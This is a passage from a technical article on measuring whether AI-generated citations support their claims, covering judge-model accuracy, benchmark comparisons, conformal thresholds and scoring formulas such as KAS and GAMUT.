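| Flan-T5 (3B), fine-tuned | 77.7 | 44.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 |

GPT-4 reached 85.1% overall accuracy only because contradictions were a small part of the test. When it missed one, it usually labelled the claim attributable, which is the most harmful mistake for a reader. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly judging its own output, and Yue and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its score.

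The ranking changed on the simulated test set, where the fine-tuned Vicuna scored 66.0% and GPT-4 scored 55.6%, probably because Vicuna had learned the patterns of the edits in training. Prompt wording also affected accuracy. On the New Bing examples, ChatGPT scored 45.1% with instructions written for attribution and 61.7% with instructions borrowed from natural language inference.

Yue and colleagues also read through GPT-4's mistakes, of which there were about 36:

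- In 30.6%, it missed a fine detail such as a date or a number, as in the ketchup case.
- In 22.2%, it misunderstood the labels, as with the release date of *GTA 6*.
- In 13.9%, it failed at a comparison or other symbolic operation, as with the Amazon salary.
- In the remaining third, it overlooked context or didn't base its decision on the reference, and may have relied on its own knowledge.

That last problem accounted for 79.4% of ChatGPT's errors, so the stronger model was already much better at keeping to the source.

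### AttributionBench and the limits of the labels

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on a wider range of material. It combined seven datasets, reduced the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", and balanced the two. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on examples from four of the datasets, had an average F1 of 77.7 on new examples from those four and 81.9 on the other three. GPT-4, prompted to reason before answering, scored 73.3 and 78.9. An inference model with 11 billion parameters did about as well without training on the benchmark, at 72.2 and 80.5. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, no judge scored above 61.8.

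They then examined 321 errors made by prompted GPT-3.5. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail. For example, it took "fell out of favor with the regime" to mean that a Party leader had become a traitor. Another 26.8% arose because annotators usually saw the whole web page, while the model received only an extract copied from it. Some of these "errors" may therefore have been reasonable decisions about incomplete evidence.

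Even the error analysis contains a doubtful case. The claim was that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland would not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotators labelled the claim "attributable", which looks right because 24 years before 2026 is 2002, but Li and colleagues list it as a claim that the extract can't support.

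Changing the instructions helped little. GPT-3.5 accepted too many claims, and telling it to check every detail mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Giving it the user's question and the full answer didn't help either, because it sometimes rejected a supported claim for failing to answer the question. This is another reason to rewrite each claim to make sense on its own before giving it to the judge.

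#### Current judges

Newer models have improved only slowly on these benchmarks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares the leading judges as of mid-November 2026 on LLM-AggreFact's 29,320 test claims. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, less than four points above the older GPT-4o. The top five are "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and attach probabilities to them instead of writing text. On ExpertQA, the six best published systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

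The labels probably explain part of this plateau. If annotators relied on a page that the judge never receives, even a better judge will lack that evidence. Current judges may therefore be more accurate than their scores indicate, and a difference of a point or less between two of them is weak evidence that one is better.

Combining judges hasn't raised the scores much either. Hobbs and Hinson's own system sends each claim to two cheap models, then to a stronger third model unless both label the claim supported with high confidence. It counts a contradiction only when two models give that label. The system scored 79.5% on the full test, level with the best single model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0%, not significantly different from the 79.6% the stronger model scored alone.

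The combined system accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims than the stronger model did, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The cheap models were most useful for easy cases. They settled 20% of the claims between them, and 98.7% of those decisions were right.

### Bias behind similar F1 scores

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on a report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. They introduced errors into about 60% of the claims, using 19 kinds of edit, such as swapping cause and effect or linking to a page on the wrong topic. They extracted the 624 pairs of claims and links with the method from *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which checks whether each link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Only the relevance and support checks need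 a judge. If a report calls a Taylor series a finite sum and links to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, the link passes on relevance and fails on support.

The table gives each judge's F1 for claims that should pass, with 95% confidence intervals for factual support.

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |
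| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |

The judges' intervals for support all overlap, so the test doesn't show which judge is best at it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B.

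Similar F1 scores concealed opposite habits. Only 18.4% of the pairs, or 115, had factual support. Leung and colleagues report how many of these each judge wrongly rejected, and the remaining counts follow from the F1 scores:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims accepted | 94 | 61 |
| Supported claims rejected | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | about 71 | about 12 |
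| Pass-rate drift | +8.0 points | −6.7 points |

GPT-5.4-mini accepted about six times as many bad citations, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the good ones. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main failure on support was rejecting good citations. This fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini made the opposite mistake far more often. The bias matters especially when developers use a judge's labels as a training reward, since a model will learn whatever the judge accepts.

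All eight judges were too strict on relevance, accepting 42.9% to 72.0% of the pages, compared with 79.3% in the gold labels. This was partly because the instructions told the judge to consider whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", which mixes relevance with support. A judge following them could reject the calculus textbook as irrelevant because it contradicts the claim.

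The gold labels also have a weakness, because two of the eight judges under test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, helped produce them. Six models labelled every pair, and a human reviewer then checked their decisions and settled the 378 on which they disagreed. GPT-5-mini and Opus each came first on one of the two criteria. Leung and colleagues don't think the overlap affected their main findings. But on the disputed cases, which the human decided, Opus fell to 0.672 on support and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780. With only one report and one round of human review, the ranking is much less certain than the finding that judges differ in strictness.

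### When judges flag different claims

Strictness has a direct effect on the error rate that an evaluator reports. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, five judges checked the same answers to questions about scientific literature. The share of unsupported citations rose from about 3% with the most lenient judge to about 18% with the strictest. The researchers had first tested the judges on 208 human-labelled scientific claims from SciFact:

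| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (3B) | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an inference model | 25% | 97% |

Three of these judges also return a score between 0 and 1, and their scores were about equally good, with an AUROC of 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from each judge's threshold between "supported" and "unsupported", which an evaluator can change.

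The paper attributes much of the rise from 3% to 18% to false alarms, because the strict judges rejected so many supported claims in SciFact. This is plausible but not certain, because DeBERTa's error rates clearly changed with the material. It accepted only a quarter of the supported claims in SciFact but 82% of a sample of the new citations. Without human labels for the new citations, the true rate of unsupported citations remains unknown.

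#### Agreement on each label

The three judges with scores also labelled the same 300 cited sentences. Overall agreement looks high because nearly all the sentences passed, so the paper measures agreement for each label separately. If two judges flag *a* and *b* sentences as unsupported, and *d* of these are the same, their agreement on what to flag is

2*d* / (*a* + *b*)

The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, with 5 flagged by both. Their agreement on what to flag, calculated as twice the overlap divided by the two judges' combined total, is 10/33, or 0.30. On supported sentences it is 0.96, since they accepted 287 and 280 sentences, with 272 in common. Across all three pairs of judges, agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on which sentences were supported and 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag.

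Different thresholds can't explain all of this. If AttrScore and GPT-4o ranked the sentences in the same order, GPT-4o's 20 flags would include all 13 of AttrScore's. A developer who used AttrScore's flags to decide what to fix would work on a largely different list from one who used GPT-4o's.

#### The same problem on older benchmarks

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found a similar pattern on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had nearly equal balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%), but on 5 of 14 datasets, both judges flagged fewer than half of the claims that either flagged. On the same measure, AttrScore and GPT-4o overlap by only 18% (5 of 28). This figure is lower partly because errors are rarer, since Godbole and Jia also found less overlap on datasets with few unsupported claims.

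They traced several practical consequences:

- **Error rates.** On one set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. Their balanced accuracy on the set was the same.
- **Whole answers.** If one unsupported claim makes an answer fail, mistakes on single claims add up. The two errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.
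- **Rankings.** GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs of systems, either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing a real one. It never reversed a significant difference, however.

Godbole and Jia also found that judges relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words. A judge with this bias could accept a chatbot's claim that "The Quay Street footbridge is 150 metres long and is made of steel", because only one number differs from the source.

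### A threshold with a guarantee

An evaluator who can't find a perfect judge can still control how many bad citations get past an imperfect one. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* does this with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known labels to set a threshold. The judge must return a score, where a higher score means that support is more likely. The evaluator then takes these steps:

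1. Collect *n* citations that people have found to be unsupported.
2. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
4. Calculate the rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
5. Use the *k*-th score as the threshold τ, and flag every new citation that scores τ or lower.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.10, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90. If the 90th score from the bottom is 0.42, the evaluator flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less.

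If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in the combined order, from below the lowest known score to above the highest. In 90 of these positions, it is no higher than the 90th-lowest known score, so the rule catches the citation with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the judge is or how its scores are distributed.

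With a poor judge, meeting the guarantee sends more good citations to the review pile, because they get low scores too. The 90% is an average over possible sets of known unsupported citations. With *n* = 99, one particular set can easily give a threshold that catches 87% or 93%. For α = 0.10, at least nine known unsupported citations are necessary, because with *n* = 8 the rank would be 9 and there is no ninth score.

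#### Why the threshold failed to transfer

The researchers first set the threshold with QASA, a set of questions about research papers. As examples of unsupported citations, they used other passages from the same paper. On new examples of this kind, thresholds set to catch 90%, 94% and 98% of unsupported citations caught almost exactly those shares.

The same thresholds did badly on 71 SciFact claims that people had labelled as unsupported. The threshold for 90% (0.42) caught only 37% of them, and the threshold for 98% caught 61%. The QASA passages were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. The SciFact evidence was directly about the claim but contradicted it, and these pairs scored 0.50 on average, so many were above a threshold that suited the easier cases. The counting argument didn't apply because the new citations came from a different source than the known ones.

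Using the harder cases to set the threshold raised it to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate. But at 0.83 the judge would flag about 46% of the citations in real answers, compared with a few per cent at the original threshold. Improving the judge would therefore help more than adjusting the threshold further. The SciFact cases are close to the hardest that a system would produce, so the original threshold would probably catch between 37% and 90% of real errors.

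The paper recommends labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under test and calculating a new threshold from those. But flagged citations have low scores by definition, so the sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the judge missed, and the new threshold will be too low. A random sample avoids this, but it needs to be larger. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, 200 random citations will contain only about 10 unsupported ones to set the threshold with.

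### Validating a judge on one's own data

A good result on one dataset says little about the next. When Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein chose the scorer with the best average on all but one dataset and then tried it on the remaining one, it fell short of the best scorer there by 0.172 AUROC on average. A developer therefore has to test the judge on output from the system that it will check:

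1. **Draw a random sample of claims from the system's real output.** Add extra examples of rare or difficult kinds, such as contradictions, close copies of the source with one wrong detail, heavy paraphrases and claims that depend on distant parts of a document. Keep the extra examples separate, since they would distort an estimate of the overall error rate.

2. **Give people and the judge the same evidence.** If the judge receives an extract, the annotators should label the claim from that extract. If they need the whole page, the judge needs it too.

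3. **Have two people label each claim without seeing the judge's label.** They should settle their disagreements by referring to the written definitions and mark the cases that remain unclear. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that ambiguous labels substantially change how judges rank, according to *Cited but Not Verified*.

4. **Choose the prompt on one part of the data and test it on another.** When the researchers behind the conformal threshold compared two prompts for AttrScore, the first had the higher kappa on the claims they used for development (0.46 against 0.33). On 802 new claims, the second was clearly better (0.57 against 0.38).

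5. **Count each kind of error.** The report should give the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects and the pass-rate drift. With more than two labels, a table of human labels against the judge's labels will show, for instance, how many contradictions it calls attributable. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a judge catches 40 of 50 unsupported claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

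6. **Set the threshold for the job.** To estimate how often a system makes errors, choose the threshold that brings the drift closest to zero. In one of Godbole and Jia's tests, this cut the average error in the estimated rate from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy raised it to 20.2. To catch a fixed share of bad citations, use the conformal method with unsupported citations from the system's own output.

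7. **Record the judge's exact version, prompt and threshold, and publish them with the results.** Repeat the test on a fresh sample whenever the judge, the system or the type of source changes. When comparing two systems, check the judge on claims from both, because it may be stricter with one writing style than with the other.

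## Turning labels into a single score

A developer who has to sort thousands of answers usually wants one number for each. The simplest is the share of claims that are fully supported. Only the first of the five sentences in the Quay Street answer is fully supported, so its score is 1/5, or 0.20. The other four count as zero, whatever is wrong with them.

### Weighted precision and recall

At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues gave credit for partial support. A sentence and its first link earn 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Two scores divide the same points by different totals:

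- weighted precision = points / number of sentences with a link
- weighted recall = points / number of sentences

The Quay Street answer gets 1 point for the opening date and 0.5 for the sentence about steel and upkeep. Its precision is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and its recall is 1.5/5 = 0.30. Recall is lower only because the sentence about popularity has no link. For any answer scored this way, recall equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a link (here 0.375 × 4/5).

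Precision measures how far a reader can trust the links in an answer, and recall measures how much of the answer those links support. Most runs at TREC 2024 had similar or identical scores on both, but some did not. In the judgements people made from scratch, ldilab_gpt_4o had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, so roughly 64% of its sentences had a link. It came fifth by precision and about 23rd by recall.

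The chatbot could easily raise its precision by deleting doubtful links. If it removed the link from its sentence about the bridge's length, precision would rise from 0.375 to 0.50 and recall would stay at 0.30, although the length would still be wrong. Thakur and colleagues intend precision to penalise unnecessary citations, but a useless second link doesn't lower the score when judges check only the first link in each sentence.

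Giving half credit for partial support is also a value judgment. An answer scores 0.5 if every sentence is partially supported, or if half the sentences are fully supported and the other half are invented. A reader may well prefer the second kind of answer if the invented sentences are easy to spot, or the first if they are not.

Neither score measures whether the answer is useful. Upadhyay and colleagues kept both formulas for TREC 2025, where the run no-llm-refined got the best support score from human judges, 0.84. People also checked the content of 20 runs against lists of "vital" facts that a good answer should include. No-llm-refined came last, covering an average of 6% of them. Kun-Third came first with 39%, but scored only 0.36 on support. A system can get a high support score by making a few safe statements, so a developer needs a separate measure of content.

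### ClaimVer's attribution score

TREC's formulas score both contradicted and unsupported sentences as zero. Dammu and colleagues instead penalise contradictions in their Knowledge Graph Attribution Score (KAS), which rates, from 0 to 1, how well a text agrees with the graph. They propose using it to rank and filter texts and to fine-tune models.

The calculation starts with a claim weight, *c*, for each label:

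| Label | Claim weight |
|---|---|
| Attributable | 2 |
| Extrapolatory, with at least one relevant fact in the graph | 1 |
| Extrapolatory, with no relevant fact | 0 |
| No attribution (words lost in splitting) | 0 |
| Contradictory | −1 |

An extrapolatory claim can receive a point because the graph has some relevant information, even if it isn't enough to confirm or refute the claim. This is more lenient than TREC's half credit, which requires support for part of the sentence.

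The second number is a match score, *m*, which measures how closely the claim matches the facts that the judge selected for it:

*m* = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × entity overlap

Similarity compares the meaning of the claim and the facts, using numerical representations called embeddings. Entity overlap is the share of the people, places and other entities in the claim that also appear in the facts. Similarity helps when the graph refers to an example of an entity instead of the entity itself, as when the claim is about Boeing 737 models and the graph refers to the Boeing 737 MAX.

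Multiplying each weight by its match score and adding the results gives a total, *x*. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

*x* = *m*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *m*<sub>*n*</sub>*c*<sub>*n*</sub>

KAS = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−γ*x*</sup>), where γ = 1 if *x* ≥ 0 and γ = 3 if *x* < 0

A total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5. The exponent is three times as large for totals below zero, so the score falls faster there. Dammu and colleagues chose this shape because they think errors should usually lower the score more than valid text raises it.

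They also suggest that the match score can serve as a proxy for the judge's confidence, but it mainly measures overlap. The highest match score in their six worked examples, 0.942, is for the claim about Crater Lake, which the graph only partly supports. The lake and the park both match, and the unsupported part, "main feature", is not an entity. The weak claim about Airbus's base in Blagnac gets a low match score (0.505), so low scores identify some doubtful labels but not all of them.

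#### Recomputing the published examples

The printed formula adds up the claims' values, but the published scores fit an average. The table shows the sum and the average for each of the six examples.

| Text | Labels and match scores | KAS from the sum | KAS from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Grey's Anatomy* | attributable 0.852, attributable 0.637 | 0.952 | 0.816 |
| 2. *Batman & Robin* | attributable 0.788, attributable 0.882, extrapolatory 0 | 0.966 | 0.753 |
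| 3. Crater Lake | attributable 0.942, extrapolatory 0 | 0.868 | 0.720 |
| 4. Airbus | attributable 0.505, extrapolatory 0, extrapolatory 0 | 0.733 | 0.583 |
| 5. Benedict XVI | contradictory 0.781, extrapolatory 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.255 |
| 6. Southwest Airlines | contradictory 0.933 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

For the second text, the sum is 2 × 0.788 + 2 × 0.882 + 0 = 3.34, which gives a KAS of 0.966. Dividing the sum by three claims gives 1.113 and a KAS of 0.753, close to the 0.752 the paper reports. For the fourth text, the paper reports 0.583, which exactly matches the KAS calculated from the average. For the sixth, it reports 0.057, and the two methods agree because there is only one claim.

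The fifth text fits less exactly. Its published score of 0.248 is much closer to the average (0.255) than to the sum (0.105), but its difference from the average is too large to be a rounding error. The order of the examples also supports the average, because Dammu and colleagues list them from highest to lowest score, and the sum would put the second text above the first.

The final version of the paper still prints the sum, and the published record for Dammu and colleagues lists no correction. A developer who follows the printed formula will therefore get different scores from the ones in the paper. Suppose a knowledge graph had the same facts as the page about the Quay Street bridge, and every match score was 1 where the graph had a relevant fact. Of the answer's six claims, two are attributable, one is contradictory and three have no evidence. The sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which gives a KAS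 of 0.95, while the average is 0.5, which gives a KAS of 0.62.

The average is better than the sum because the sum favors longer texts. With match scores of 1, a text with one supported claim gets 0.88 from the sum, and a text with three gets 0.998. A text with three supported claims and two contradicted ones gets 0.98, so it ranks above the one-claim text, which has no errors.

A claim with a weight of 0 doesn't change a sum, but it pulls an average towards zero. For example, the third "claim" in the *Batman & Robin* text is only the fragment "and Batman's Back". Without it, the average would be 0.842 instead of 0.753. Evaluators who use the average should therefore remove fragments and stray stop-words before they count the claims.

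#### Testing the scale

A few simple texts show how the average behaves. Instead of ClaimVer's weights, the last column uses 1 for attributable, 0 for both kinds of extrapolatory claim and −2 for contradictory. All match scores are 1, except where the graph has no evidence.

| Claims in the text | KAS with ClaimVer's weights | KAS with weights of 1, 0 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | 0.88 | 0.73 |
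| Two supported, one contradicted | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| All extrapolatory, with relevant facts | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| One supported, one contradicted | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All without evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One supported, two contradicted | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| All contradicted | 0.05 | 0.002 |

With ClaimVer's weights, the score can only range from 0.05 (for an average of −1) to 0.88 (for an average of 2). A score of 0.88 is therefore a perfect result and doesn't mean that 12% of the text was unsupported.

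The middle of the scale is more of a problem, because a text with known errors can score as high as, or higher than, a text about which the graph has no information, which scores 0.50. A text with one supported claim and one contradicted claim averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and scores 0.62. One supported claim cancels two contradicted ones, so a text that is wrong on two points out of three scores 0.50. For most uses, the text with known errors should rank lower.

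The steeper curve doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the claims have been averaged, and only if the average is negative. It also doesn't change how texts rank, because a higher average gives a higher KAS whatever the value of γ. The penalty matters only when a developer uses the size of the score, for example to set a cut-off or to average the scores of many texts.

For each error to lower the score more, the penalty has to apply before the claims are combined. If the value of every contradicted claim were multiplied by 3, one supported and one contradicted claim would average (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. The ordinary sigmoid would then give 0.38, below the 0.50 for no evidence.

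Changing the weights also works. With weights of 1, 0 and −2, the same text averages −0.5 and scores 0.18 on ClaimVer's curve. But these weights rank a text with two supported claims and one contradicted claim the same as a text with no evidence at all, which may be too harsh for an encyclopedia article with one wrong date. The choice of weights depends on how many supported claims should make up for one contradicted claim, which is half a claim in ClaimVer and two with the alternative weights.

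The weight for extrapolatory claims also has a large effect. If the judge listed any fact about the Quay Street bridge as relevant to each of the three extrapolatory claims, and the match scores were 1, the average would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the KAS from 0.62 to 0.73, even though the answer and the evidence were the same. In practice, a low match score limits the effect. For example, the second claim about Benedict XVI adds only 0.065 to the total.

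#### A formula with the penalty built in

GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), scores contradictions more heavily from the start. It works in the opposite direction from attribution scoring, by checking whether a response contains the facts that a good answer needs. The reasoning is similar, though. If a missing fact and a contradicted fact cost the same, a cautious answer gets no advantage over a confidently wrong one. The score is

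*s* = (*M* + λ*P* + μ*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + |μ|*C*)

where the response meets *M* checks, partly meets *P*, misses *S* and contradicts *C*. The constant λ sets the credit for a partly met check, and μ is a negative number that sets the penalty for a contradiction. The penalty also appears in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

The same formula can score attribution labels if *S* counts the claims without support. With illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and μ = −2, the unsplit Quay Street answer gets (1 + 0.5 − 2)/(1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = −0.08. An answer with no support and no contradictions gets 0, so the Quay Street answer ranks just below it, whereas ClaimVer's weights rank the Quay Street answer higher. An answer with one supported and one contradicted claim gets −0.33. This scale is also easier to interpret than KAS because full support gives exactly 1.

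#### The accuracy of ClaimVer's labels

The score depends on a classifier that Dammu and colleagues tested only in part. Their best result, 89.2% accuracy, covers only the 1,031 of 1,677 test claims (61%) that the model split exactly as in the reference. The labels for the other 646 may be less accurate, since claims that are hard to split may also be hard to judge.

For comparison with the 89.2%, a program that called every claim extrapolatory would agree with 64% of the reference labels in the full test set. GPT-4 wrote the first version of those labels, which the researchers then checked by hand, so the test partly measures how well a smaller model can imitate GPT-4.

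An earlier version of the paper reported 99.8% accuracy on 1,052 matching claims out of 1,675. Dammu and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 often assigned the wrong label, and they wrote a second prompt to correct this for the final version. They also changed some of the models. The final version's lower figure is probably more realistic, since its data were labelled more carefully.

If the classifier were right 89.2% of the time and its errors were independent, all the labels in a three-claim text would be right about 71% of the time. In a short text, one wrong label can change the score substantially. For example, when the match scores are 1, changing one of two supported claims to "contradictory" lowers the KAS from 0.88 to 0.62.

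### Errors in long answers

An average avoids the sum's bias towards long texts, but it can hide a serious error, such as a wrong drug dose. Adding correct claims to an answer raises its average without making the dose safer. With match scores of 1, a text with one contradicted claim has a KAS of 0.85 if it also has nine supported claims, and 0.86 if it has 19. A text with only supported claims has a KAS of 0.88.

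*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found this effect by recalculating the share of supported claims as each response went on. Responses with wrong key information started with low scores because the false claims came early. Their scores then rose as they added correct but less important details. Normal responses and responses that left out the key information had high scores throughout.

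A scorer can give important claims more weight, but someone has to decide which claims are important. The same paper tried a linear scheme, in which each claim counts for more than the one ranked below it, but left it out of the main measures because claims often have no strict order. GAMUT instead sorts its checks into three tiers, from "Answer-Critical" to "Context", scores each tier separately and combines the scores with fixed weights. Because the weights don't depend on the number of checks, a long list of minor details can't outweigh a few essential facts.

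#### Scoring by the worst claim

Another option is to score a text by its weakest part. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) rates each sentence by how strongly a language model's probability for it depends on the source. For detecting answers that contain an unsupported sentence, using the lowest sentence score instead of the mean raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814 on RAGTruth, a set of answers with labelled errors, and from 0.608 to 0.697 on another dataset, TofuEval. These gains came from a 14-billion-parameter model. Smaller models showed no significant difference on RAGTruth, and there was none on a third dataset, RAGBench.

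The result fits what the test measured, because one bad sentence makes an answer count as faulty, and a mean averages that sentence's score with those of all the good ones. For measuring how much of an answer a reader can use, the lowest score would discard most of the relevant information.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines the two approaches in its FED score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

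FED = 1 − (*s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *s*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Here *s* is the score for each claim. The part after the minus sign is the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores than an ordinary mean. For claims that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43, so FED is 0.57. If the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it, that claim scores zero or below and the whole text gets the worst result, 1. The Quay Street answer would get 1 because of its claim about the bridge's length.

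This rule suits a check before publication, where one contradiction is reason enough to stop. It also makes the result very sensitive to the judge. Suppose 19 claims score 0.9 and the last scores 0.01, which gives a FED of 0.28. If the judge gave the last claim −0.01 instead, FED would jump to 1.

Such a rule is more likely to flag long answers by mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of sound claims as contradictory, and the errors are independent, the rule will flag about 10% of flawless answers with five claims and 64% of those with 50. An evaluator who uses the rule on long answers should have a second judge or a person confirm each contradiction.

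#### Averaging over many answers

Length again affects the result when an evaluator combines the scores of several answers. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has 18 claims, of which nine are supported. Pooling all the claims gives 11/20, or 0.55. Averaging the two answers' supported shares gives (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) averages over answers, so that a long response doesn't count for more because it contains more claims. It also extracts at most eight claims from each response, which limits the amount of checking but may leave part of a long answer unscored. Averaging over answers is a natural way to estimate what a user can expect from a typical answer. Pooling all claims is better for estimating what share of a system's claims have support. The two figures can differ a lot, so anyone publishing a result should state which one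 it is.

### One number or four shares

The choice of formula can matter more than the difference between two systems. The same six labels for the split Quay Street answer give all of these results:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of claims supported, or weighted recall | 0.33 |
| Weighted precision | 0.40 |
| KAS, from the average | 0.62 |
| KAS, from the printed sum | 0.95 |
| KAS with weights of 1, 0 and −2, from the average | 0.50 |
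| GAMUT's formula with μ = −2 | 0 (on a scale from −1 to 1) |

Reporting the share of claims with each label avoids this problem. The answer's claims are 33% attributable, 33% extrapolatory, 17% contradictory and 17% unattributed, so a reader can see that one claim in six contradicts the page and another one in six has no link to check. Readers can also apply a different formula to the shares if the evaluator reports the number of claims and lists partial support separately where the scheme allows it.

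The reverse calculation is impossible. With match scores of 1, the average behind KAS is

*x* = 2*A* + *E* − *C*

where *A* is the share of attributable claims, *E* the share of extrapolatory claims with relevant facts and *C* the share of contradictory claims. Many combinations give the same *x*. A KAS of 0.73 could describe a text in which the graph settles none of the claims, or one in which it supports two thirds and contradicts one third. The first text needs better evidence and the second needs corrections.

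A single number is still useful for ranking a large collection or choosing which texts to check first, because sorting by four shares requires a rule for combining them. Instead of using a weighted average, a developer could set aside every text with a contradicted claim for review, then rank the rest by their share of attributable claims. This avoids deciding how many correct claims make up for an error, but it depends heavily on how well the judge recognises contradictions.

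An evaluator who does publish a single score should report the four shares beside it, along with the number of claims, the weights and the averaging method. For KAS, that includes whether the total is a sum or an average.

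## Using the scores to compare, diagnose and train language models

### Comparing systems

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) used citation scores to compare systems that answer questions about scientific research. Their own system searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations and then revises the draft. They report three scores, each from 0 to 100. Citation recall *R* is the percentage of statements needing a source that are supported by their citations. Citation precision *P* is the percentage of citations that support their statement and aren't redundant. Citation F1 combines the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

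*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* uses a fixed attribution model to judge support. The Quay Street answer has a recall of 20 (one sentence in five), a precision of 25 (one link in four) and an F1 of 22.

The table gives results for 100 computer science questions. GPT-4o-turbo scored correctness, mostly by checking each answer for key points that experts had listed.

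| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o without search | 45.0 | 0.1 |

The two scores rank the first four systems in opposite order, even though the correctness score includes some credit for citations. Choosing by citation F1 would therefore mean picking the system with the lowest correctness score of the four. Citation F1 is more useful for comparing versions of one system. When GPT-4o searched the same papers but wrote its answer in one step, it scored 52.4 for correctness and 31.1 for citations. OpenScholar's extra rounds of searching and revision raised both scores.

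#### Audits of deep-research systems

Deep-research systems write long reports, so they produce many more citations to check. *Cited but Not Verified* tests 14 models with three yes-or-no checks. A program tests whether each link works, and a judge model decides whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. A page that contradicts the sentence, omits the fact or leaves the judge uncertain counts as a failure. The researchers calibrated the judge's decisions about support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand. The table shows five of the models.

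| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
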